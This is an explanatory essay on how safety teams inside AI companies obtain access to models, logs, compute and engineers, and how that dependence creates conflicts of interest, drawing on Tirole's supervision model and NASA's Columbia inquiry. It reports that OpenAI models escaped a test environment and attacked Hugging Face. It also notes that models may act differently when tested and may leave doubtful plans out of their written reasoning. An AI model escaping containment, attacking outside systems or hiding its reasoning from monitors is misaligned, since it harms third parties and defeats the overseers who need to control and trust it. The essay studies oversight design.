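# When safety investigators depend on the investigated team for access

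## What safety teams inside AI companies need in order to review a model

Companies that build large AI models have safety teams that test those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A safety team might check whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer systems on its own, or deceive the people who supervise it. A research, product or infrastructure team (the reviewed team) trained the model or runs the machines it sits on. The safety team can examine only what the reviewed team, or someone above both teams, lets it access.

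Access here consists of credentials, knowledge and cooperation. Credentials are the accounts and permissions that open a system or a store of data. Knowledge is an understanding of how the system works, where its records are and what they mean. Cooperation is the willingness of the people who run the system to answer questions, repair a broken tool or mention a problem nobody asked about. A company can provide one of these without the others. For example, a reviewer may have a valid login to an enormous store of logs but nobody to explain what the entries mean.

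### One review from start to finish

The safety team first has to learn that the model exists, which can be hard because a developer may have several models in training or in use by its own staff. Some of the risk arrives before release, when employees set a new model to work on company systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly divided the company's safeguards into those for research, for internal use and for release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on unreleased models and on the review that precedes internal use. The researchers who start a training run can notify the safety team, or executives can require them to. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training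 by reward), though OpenAI was still writing the framework. A rule of that kind would bring reviewers in early. A team that hears late has to review a model that colleagues already depend on, perhaps with a release date already set.

The team also needs a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Training may continue afterward, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the version that customers get. The team often needs a version without the usual refusals as well, because testers learn little about what a model knows about pathogens if it declines to discuss them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic's staff assessed the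 overall level of risk on Mythos. Testers who had only Fable would have measured the model and its safeguards together, with no good way to separate their effects.

The people who guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, decide who gets a checkpoint, and they have good reason to limit access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, allows only authorised staff to access unreleased models, at a limited rate and under monitoring, and its protections for the weights include approval by several people. Anthropic outlined similar plans in October 2024: temporary access with the fewest permissions needed, a justification and another employee's approval each time, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. The companies wrote these rules to prevent theft, but a safety team presumably has to request access under them like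 anyone else, and its review can stall at each approval.

Safety teams also need computing time. Much of testing is elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform at its best. Testers may have the model answer one question many times and keep the best answer (best-of-N), or have it reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), and both take more computing time. In a 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked such basic techniques, although it thought the risk that it had seriously underrated its models was low. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. The company defended the delay, saying the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

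Testers who are short of time or computing power are much more likely to miss an ability the model has than to find one it lacks, so these shortages tend to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledges this in its governance framework, which treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The people who run the computing clusters can grant safety teams time on them, within priorities that executives set. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused much of its research computing until it had secured each workload. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, were still waiting in mid-August, and the company was moving safety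 work and alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) to the new systems first. The safety teams benefited from this priority, but they had not set it themselves.

A model may act differently when there are signs that it is being tested, so tests alone cannot establish how it behaves in ordinary use. Reviewers also read logs of what the model did in training and when staff used it, along with the reasoning it writes out as it works through a task. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI says it gathers evidence through fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment. An alignment assessment by Anthropic also drew on informal reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal deployment and a review of training data.

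The teams that run the training and deployment systems hold most of these records, and they can hand them over whole, in samples or as a summary. A reviewer who gets a summary relies on someone else's judgment of what matters. Sometimes there is no record to hand over. Before it changed its monitoring in August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The wider monitoring that followed uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. The completeness of the record therefore depends partly on budget, which managers decide long before a reviewer asks to see a log. Anthropic has said it plans to collect logs for all critical development work in one place, so its reviewers would presumably not have to ask each team separately.

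Then come the questions for engineers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sorted the information that an auditor inside such a company might need into four kinds:

- structural: safety policies, governance frameworks, organisation charts
- procedural: internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls
- operational: staff interviews, incident records, results of internal tests
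- technical: model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code, infrastructure

Credentials will give a reviewer access to most of the items on that list, but not to interviews, where a reviewer finds out what the documents leave out. For example, the value of a model's written reasoning as evidence may depend on how the company trained the model, a question that OpenAI's researchers have studied in work listed under OpenAI's *Research and releases*. A reviewer who does not know the training history cannot tell whether harmless-looking reasoning is reassuring. Yet companies guard their training methods closely. Anthropic's 2024 security plans, for instance, put training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) behind clearance levels.

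Engineers who are allowed to talk to reviewers still need time to do so. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the people who know a system best may already be busy with its successor. Partial answers damage a review in ways that are hard for the reviewer to notice, because a reviewer cannot ask about a component that nobody has mentioned.

Last, the team writes its findings and passes them to whoever decides on release. A finding is often a judgement about a threshold. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. If the team records gaps in its access, they appear in the report as uncertainty, and their effect depends largely on how the decision-makers interpret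 it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold merely because its staff could not rule the possibility out. Under that practice, a reviewed team that holds back a checkpoint risks a stricter verdict on its own model, but it faces no such risk if executives treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, describes that last step in some detail. The main document is a Risk Report, which the company undertakes to publish every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. In-house subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the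 comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

They send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. The trust is a separate body that helps choose directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that its models add comparatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose.

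So the experts test and advise, and two executives decide whether to release the model. The experts' protection comes mainly from the number of people who see their work. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. Anthropic's procedures do not entitle the drafters to a checkpoint, logs or an engineer's time. The closest provision is the officer's duty to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", and the officer is also one of the two people who approve the release.

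OpenAI divides roles in much the same way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which senior leadership accepts or rejects. According to OpenAI, these recommendations range from approval to a demand for further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's board has somewhat more power, at least on paper. OpenAI (2025) says the board's safety committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns.

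### The three lines model, and where safety teams sit in it

Many listed companies, especially financial ones, divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) applies it to AI developers. The first line is the people who make and run the product, who are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line provides them with expertise, and also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the core work, is separate from senior management, and tells the board directly whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. Outside auditors and regulators are even further removed from the core work. Schuett also cites some critics of the three lines model.

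Most AI safety teams seem to fit loosely in the second line. They test and challenge, but they answer to executives, and some also build things. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain them, so it was judging risks that its own work was partly meant to address. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July and handed its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. TNW added that the company had folded safety back into research that same month. On either account, the reviewers work close to the people who build the models. In the third line, Gomez and colleagues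 saw little evidence that anyone yet gives assurance about company-wide controls at AI developers. Proposals for internal audit aim to fill that gap.

The lines differ chiefly in independence, which people easily confuse with objectivity. A unit is independent if its circumstances don't let the party it reviews influence the review. This depends above all on the reporting line, meaning the person or body that the unit answers to and that sets its budget, pay and leadership. A person is objective if they are unbiased. A tester can be objective even when the head of research controls their unit's budget, and a wholly separate unit can employ someone who made up their mind in advance.

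Anthropic's criteria for selecting outside reviewers of its Risk Reports cover both independence and objectivity. For independence, the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. For objectivity, or at least the appearance of it, individual reviewers must have no relatives, romantic partners or housemates at the company. An in-house safety team could not meet the first criterion, since the company pays its salaries. But a company can still choose how much say the reviewed team's managers have over the reviewers, and on what terms the reviewers get access.

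### What access should rest on

Views differ on what a safety team's access should rest on. It can rest on goodwill, where safety staff work beside the team they review and that team lets them in because it knows them. It can rest on a company rule, such as a charter in which the board gives an internal auditor the right to see any record. Legislators can write the right into law, as they have for inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within. The two sides can agree on terms for a single exercise beforehand, as security testers do before a simulated attack. Or the company can contract with an outside organisation and open its systems to that organisation's staff, as OpenAI did for an investigation after the Hugging Face attack. These arrangements provide different parts of access. A law or charter can force someone to hand over credentials and documents, but it is much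 less clear that either can make an engineer volunteer what the documents omit. Goodwill can encourage engineers to volunteer it, but may weaken when a finding threatens a release.

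## The conflicts of interest that come from needing access

A safety team that gets its checkpoints, logs and explanations from the team it reviews has a reason to keep that team happy. Its members also have the ordinary conflicts of interest of employees, since the company pays them and usually wants to release its models. Even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for leniency, these pressures affect reviewers who consider themselves honest, and can change what they ask for, how long they run tests and how strongly they word the summary.

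### Launch deadlines

Companies often set release dates for commercial reasons, and testing gets whatever time remains after training. If training finishes two weeks late and the release date doesn't move, the safety team loses two weeks. A reviewer short of time will probably drop the evidence that takes longest to get, such as tests that need approval to work with the weights or an interview with a busy engineer. The reviewed team can therefore keep evidence out of the review by responding slowly, without refusing any request.

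In the July 2026 memo that merged safety with research, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that demands on safety were growing because the company was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well documented, but the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards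 afterwards comes from the employees.

A longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that according to OpenAI staff, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. Brockman seems to have had commercial duties too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he announced a change in the revenue organisation's leadership that August. A safety employee who wants another week of tests may then have to ask an executive who also has commercial reasons to avoid a delay, although someone has to weigh safety against sales and a president is an obvious person to do it.

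David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, described the pressure from the safety team's side. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working. He still thought OpenAI fell short of the necessary care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

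Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes more of the essay, using quotations from TechCrunch. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of flying aeroplanes safely or running nuclear reactors. He and his colleagues were usually too busy to consider big changes, and he thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the company.

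In those quotations Robinson complains about pace, culture and missing expertise, but he does not claim that anyone at OpenAI denied him a model, a record or an interview, or made him change a finding. His account is therefore good evidence that launches put safety work under time pressure. It is only indirect evidence about access, because it suggests that people who have access may not have time to use it.

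OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. Constantin reports one case that supports the first claim. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests.

### Budgets and computing time

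Executives divide a company's computing power among training runs, products and safety work. A head of research who helps decide the split also influences how thoroughly testers can examine the research division's models. Cutting the testers' share looks like an ordinary management decision and doesn't require anyone to dispute a finding. It also tends to favour the reviewed team, since hurried or shallow tests make a model look safer.

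The best-known dispute of this kind concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to this new team, whose job was to prevent AI from disempowering humanity or driving it extinct. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If both percentages refer to the same total, the team got at most about a tenth of what OpenAI had promised.

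The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI folded it into wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities for quite some time. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial.

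According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that he did not feel much in tune with traditional work on AI safety, but that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". His reply was about priorities and did not rebut the computing figures.

The Superalignment dispute is relevant because the pledge of computing time was public and specific, yet the team apparently had no way to enforce it. A safety team with only an informal understanding about its computing time would be in an even weaker position. Superalignment did long-term research rather than launch reviews, so the dispute is not an example of testers softening a report.

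### Careers, shares and one's own work

AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester holds $2 million in shares and that postponing a launch would lower their price by 5%. A finding that delayed the launch would then cost the tester $100,000. Shares also give the tester some reason to be careful, since a disaster would lower the price much more than a delay. But the loss from a delay comes within weeks and is easy to blame on the tester, whereas a disaster may never happen, and if it does, many people will share the blame.

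A tester also depends on the company for promotions and the next job. The Next Web lists several safety teams that OpenAI has closed since 2024. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and the Mission Alignment team ended in February 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI may have had good reasons each time, and the closures are not evidence of retaliation. But a tester who expects the team to last a year or two may well need another job in the research organisation afterwards, perhaps under a manager whose model the tester has just criticised. Fear of dismissal could also discourage criticism. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three safety employees whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 said it had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they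 had mishandled sensitive information.

Another conflict arises because the people who know a system well enough to review it have often helped to build it. For example, an engineer who writes a monitor to flag suspicious actions by a model may later have to judge whether the monitor would catch sabotage. Pride can bias that judgment. The engineer will also probably test the monitor against the kinds of sabotage it was designed for and overlook the kinds that nobody thought of at the time. Accountants call this conflict a self-review threat. OpenAI's former Preparedness team was exposed to it because of its double role.

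Investigators who depend on a team for access are more likely to have a conflict of interest from having worked on the system they review, because engineers are presumably most open with people who have been useful to them. A company could bar anyone who has worked on a system from reviewing it, but the review would then lose much of the company's best knowledge of where that system is weak.

### Chosen evidence and the fear of losing access

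A reviewer who cannot search the records has to ask for them, and whoever answers decides what is relevant. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs. A reviewer who reads 100 runs at random can calculate the risk of missing all ten, which is about 35%. If an engineer picks the 100 instead, and leaves out crashed runs because they look like noise, the reviewer cannot calculate that risk. The reviewer may see none of the misbehaviour if it tended to cause crashes, even though the engineer has not lied and may not know there was anything to hide.

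The reviewer will also need the engineers' help with the next model. Suppose a safety team finds a serious fault in March and needs the same engineers again in April. The engineers may not be able to cancel the safety team's logins, but they can take a week to answer each question, answer it literally and stop mentioning problems that nobody asked about. A reviewer who foresees this may soften the report by calling the fault a limitation, moving it to an appendix or raising it privately. Raising a fault privately sometimes gets it fixed faster than a formal finding would, but it also leaves the executives who decide on release less aware of the model's problems than the reviewer is.

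Fear of losing access differs from the conflicts of interest over pay and promotion because it affects conscientious reviewers most. A reviewer who doesn't care about finding the next fault loses little when the engineers stop talking to them.

### Tirole's model of principal, supervisor and agent

The economist Jean Tirole gave this kind of problem its standard form. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes a three-party hierarchy in which an agent does the work, a principal wants it done well, and a supervisor observes the agent on the principal's behalf. His examples of supervisors include a foreman between a manager and a worker, and a defence department between a government and a contractor. In an AI company, the reviewed team is the agent, the safety team is the supervisor, and the executives or the board are the principal.

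If the principal could see everything that passed between the supervisor and the worker, paying the supervisor a flat wage would remove any reason to lie. Hidden favours make this solution fail, and Tirole expected most of them not to involve money. In the working paper, a supervisor can also forge evidence, for example by understating how many faulty pieces a worker has made. In the extreme case where the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived, the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

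In Tirole's 1986 article, a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The agent knows whether its own productivity is high or low, but the principal sees only the output. A highly productive agent can reach a given output with little effort, so it wants the principal to believe that its productivity is low. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the agent's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. A supervisor with proof of high productivity can therefore claim to have found nothing, and the principal cannot tell this from an honest failure.

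This assumption fits AI testing quite well. A safety team would struggle to invent a failure, because colleagues can rerun the test that supposedly made the model misbehave, but the team could much more easily leave out a real one.

Let *w*₁ be what the supervisor receives for disclosing the evidence, *w*₀ what the supervisor receives for reporting nothing, and *B* the most that the agent would give for silence. The supervisor discloses if

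*w*₁ − *w*₀ ≥ *B*

If disclosure would cost the agent $10,000, the agent will pay up to $10,000 to prevent it, so the principal has to make disclosure worth at least $10,000 more to the supervisor than silence. The principal can also reduce *B* by giving the agent less to lose. An AI company could, for example, pay the reviewed team a smaller bonus for launching on time.

The condition changes when the favour is access. A dollar costs the giver as much as it brings the receiver, but an hour of an engineer's time may cost the reviewed team very little and lead the safety team to a fault it would never have found alone. So the right-hand side has to measure what the access is worth to the supervisor. Nobody has to make an explicit offer or threat either, which means that the supervisor is guessing at a risk. If *p* is the chance that disclosure ends the agent's cooperation, and *V* is the value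 of that cooperation to the supervisor, the condition becomes

*w*₁ − *w*₀ ≥ *p* × *V*

A principal can forbid bribes, but cannot forbid engineers to help reviewers, because the reviewers need that help to do their job. Bonuses for disclosure are also a poor remedy. They would attract people motivated by bonuses, and for a conscientious reviewer they would not make up for the faults that the team will now miss. The principal can do more by securing access from another source, so that the reviewed team has less to withhold and *V* falls.

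A supervisor can also help the agent by not looking at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to an agent who rewards the supervisor for not monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. A safety team that has to negotiate for every log is in the opposite situation. It could avoid much friction by never asking for the awkward ones, and it would then have no finding to suppress.

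### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the condition works. A safety team reviews eight models a year, each with one serious fault. It finds 75% of the faults when the reviewed team cooperates and 25% otherwise. The safety team has just found the first of these faults. If it reports a fault in full, the company fixes it. If it softens the report, the company fixes the fault only 40% of the time, but the reviewed team keeps cooperating.

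| What the team does | Faults fixed in the year |
|---|---|
| Reports fully and keeps cooperation | 1 + 7 × 0.75 = 6.25 |
| Softens once, then reports fully and keeps cooperation | 0.4 + 7 × 0.75 = 5.65 |
| Reports fully and loses cooperation at once | 1 + 7 × 0.25 = 2.75 |
| Softens every time | 0.4 + 7 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 2.5 |

A full report now gets 0.6 more faults fixed than a softened one (1 − 0.4) but puts 3.5 later fixes at risk (5.25 − 1.75). Softening the report this once gets more faults fixed overall if the chance of losing cooperation exceeds 0.6 / 3.5, or about 17%. A reviewer who cares only about getting faults fixed, and who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the engineers will stop helping, would soften the report.

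That calculation assumes that the team will report fully from then on at no risk. But when it finds the second fault, it faces much the same choice, and much the same reasoning favors softening the report again. If it softens its reports all year, the company fixes 2.5 faults. The team would have done slightly better to report the first fault in full and immediately lose all cooperation, the outcome it was trying to avoid.

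The margin is narrow. If softened reports got faults fixed half the time, softening all year would fix just over three faults and would be the better policy. The comparison therefore depends on how often softened reports get faults fixed, and a reviewer who has just agreed to soften one is likely to be optimistic about that.

The threshold also depends on how many reviews are left. With three left, it rises from 17% to 40%. With one left, the team can lose at most half a fault by reporting, so it should always report. Tirole similarly argued in 1985 that long relationships help supervisors and agents collude. He thought this helped explain why organisations use consulting firms and rotate civil servants between posts. A standing safety team never reaches its last review, because there is always another model. Rotating its members would leave each of them with fewer reviews to do, but every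 newcomer would have to learn the systems from the engineers.

Suppose the company gives the safety team a right of access that does not depend on goodwill, and that with this right the team finds 65% of faults even when the engineers are hostile. A full report then puts only 0.7 of a fault at risk (7 × 0.10), and the threshold rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. A team that reports fully and immediately loses all goodwill now gets 5.55 faults fixed in the year, about twice as many as before. The 65% is a generous assumption, because a right of access can give the team logs and checkpoints, but if most faults are found because an engineer mentions something odd in casual conversation, the true figure would be much closer to 25%.

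## The case for putting safety staff inside the teams they review

If casual conversation turns up most of the faults, a company can put its safety staff in the teams where those conversations happen. These staff sit with the researchers or product engineers, go to their planning meetings and often report to the same managers. In the three lines model, they move from the second line towards the first.

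The main argument for putting safety staff inside a team is that they can object to a plan before the team carries it out. Suppose a research team plans to reward a model for written reasoning that looks sensible. A safety engineer at the planning meeting can object that the model may simply learn to leave its doubtful plans out of the reasoning, and the team can drop the idea the same day. A separate reviewer who gets the checkpoint three months later will find sensible reasoning and have little cause to distrust it. Even if the reviewer works out what happened, fixing it means repeating part of the training, which the team will be reluctant to do in the week before a launch.

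There is some evidence that reviewers have more influence when they join a project early. It comes from research on responsible-AI staff, who look for unfairness, privacy breaches and similar harms in a technology company's AI products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom did such work or had done it. Those who had joined a project at the design stage reported good experiences, and their suggestions could change its direction. But product teams often consulted them only after training the model, when corrections had to be rushed before the deadline, if they were possible at all. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), also based on interviews, reports that by the time product teams hear of a concern, they often feel that the product is ready and that any delay is a burden.

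Embedded staff also know what to ask for. A colleague who was there when some runs crashed will notice if their logs are missing.

Safety staff also need engineers to cooperate, which is hard to achieve by issuing forms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI. After shadowed meetings and conversations with developers, it concluded that the quality of the forms was the lesser problem. The people who were supposed to fill them in resisted the process because they felt it had little to do with them. The study covers only one organisation, but it suggests that better forms won't win cooperation for a reviewer whom the engineers regard as a stranger. A separate team can also become a place where warnings go, in TNW's words, "to be filed rather than acted on".

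### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI made this argument in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as its head of safety systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese knew the subject, since she was also head of alignment, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*.

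Chen wanted to integrate safety work with the development of frontier models and give it "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also said the faster pace of releases had made safety harder to coordinate. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Chen made the remark about integration in a statement to Wired, so he may have chosen his words for outsiders as much as for staff.

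OpenAI had done much the same with the Superalignment team in 2024. Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that critics took that change as further proof that the company wasn't serious about safety. He thought the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman.

The critics in 2026, whom The Next Web does not name, objected that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. They are worried about the last week before release, while Chen's reasons mostly concern the months in which a model is developed. If Jain wants two more weeks of tests and the researchers want to release, the dispute goes first to Glaese, who is responsible for both teams. She may well decide in favour of the tests, but if she doesn't, the executives above her may never learn of the dispute. A head of safety with a separate reporting line could raise it with them directly.

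OpenAI paused training that August after the Hugging Face attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company also held back its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. So OpenAI could evidently still stop after merging safety with research. It is much harder to say whether the safety teams had anything to do with either decision, because OpenAI has not said who decided to hold back the model.

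The dispute over the Preparedness team raises the same question of who decides. TNW, which had repeated the Financial Times report without asking OpenAI for comment, added the company's denial on August 18 and conceded that it should have asked. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. The two accounts differ less than the denial suggests, because in both of them senior staff in existing teams do the work. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower role working on AI that improves itself.

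TNW complained that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI answered that the leaders for each subject all report to Jain, which does give one person an overview. However, Jain works under Glaese, so on either account a warning about catastrophic risk passes through the research organisation on its way up. Outsiders also can't easily tell who is responsible for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, which was clearer when a named team did it.

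### Relying on goodwill

Responsible-AI staff have worked close to product teams for years, usually without the power to stop a launch, so their experience gives some idea of how embedding works without that power. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). More than half worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Getting an ethical problem dealt with often depended on whom they knew and who trusted them.

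Some of these interviewees said roles inside product groups were among the arrangements starting to help. But people who already held such roles often had to describe their work in terms of product metrics, such as clicks, new users or the share of customers who leave. A reviewer whose boss measures success in clicks will struggle to justify a finding if acting on it would reduce clicks, however well the reviewer understands the system.

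The people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams agreeable, but still had to limit their requests. One said of the engineers, "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much." Interviewees tended to work closely with teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. Probably the most serious weakness of relying on goodwill for access is that it directs reviewers towards the teams that are already careful and away from those most likely to have missed something. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racially biased algorithms.

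Goodwill is also lost when people move. One intern in the same study had three bosses in three months, and frequent reorganisations broke up relationships that ethics staff had taken time to build. OpenAI's safety staff presumably had this problem in the summer of 2026. Axios lists the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Heidecke.

Some staff found ways round their lack of authority. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* describes one who negotiated "time-boxes", in which a product team agrees to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show some effort on the problem in that time. The team accepts because it knows when the delay will end. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), a study of 23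 practitioners from 17 companies, describes a data scientist whose company had repeatedly rejected the team's fairness checklists. The team instead added its questions to a privacy questionnaire that every product team had to complete before launch, so it no longer had to persuade anyone to answer them. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last, and wanted senior leaders to provide proper resources instead.

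*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In many of the studies, practitioners had to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, so some could run only surface-level tests. The review also found progress, with more dedicated posts and more routine procedures in studies since 2023.

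Most of this literature reports what responsible-AI staff think of their own position. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People who do this work are likely to want more influence than they have. None of the interview studies described here compares embedded reviewers with separate ones on the same product, so they can show that access based on goodwill is fragile, but not that a separate team would have found more.

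### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that safety representatives had attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam strike, as the case for embedding requires, but had accepted the analysis without challenging it. When asked about getting images, the most senior safety representative at headquarters deferred to the shuttle programme's managers.

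The board blamed the way NASA had organised safety more than it blamed individuals. The shuttle programme provided most of the money for the safety organisations that supported it, which in the board's view undermined their standing as independent advisers. These organisations also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. A safety officer who disagreed with the programme therefore had to argue against people who had better data and more engineers, and paid for the officer's work. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, but by 2003 the head of safety at headquarters mainly set policy and gave advice.

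The same report offers some support for embedding. The board also complained that NASA had separated the engineers who study the safety of the whole system from mainstream engineering, and that their work was too weak to affect design. So NASA's safety staff had the drawbacks of both arrangements, because they depended on the programme for money but were too far from the design work to influence it.

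The board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request for a waiver, or permission to depart from them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety organisation.

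NASA did much of this in stages. In 2003 it set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could run their own tests and analyses for any programme. It then gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it, and later moved much of that authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. Under the rules that followed, a programme's chief engineer and chief safety officer work alongside its managers every day, but the programme doesn't fund their posts. If they disagree with a manager, they can appeal through a separate chain that leads to NASA's administrator.

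The first big disagreement came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because of the risk from foam on another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The objections reached the person who made the decision, and he had to overrule them openly, whereas in 2003 the engineers' concerns had mostly stopped several levels below the administrator.

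### Combining embedding with independence

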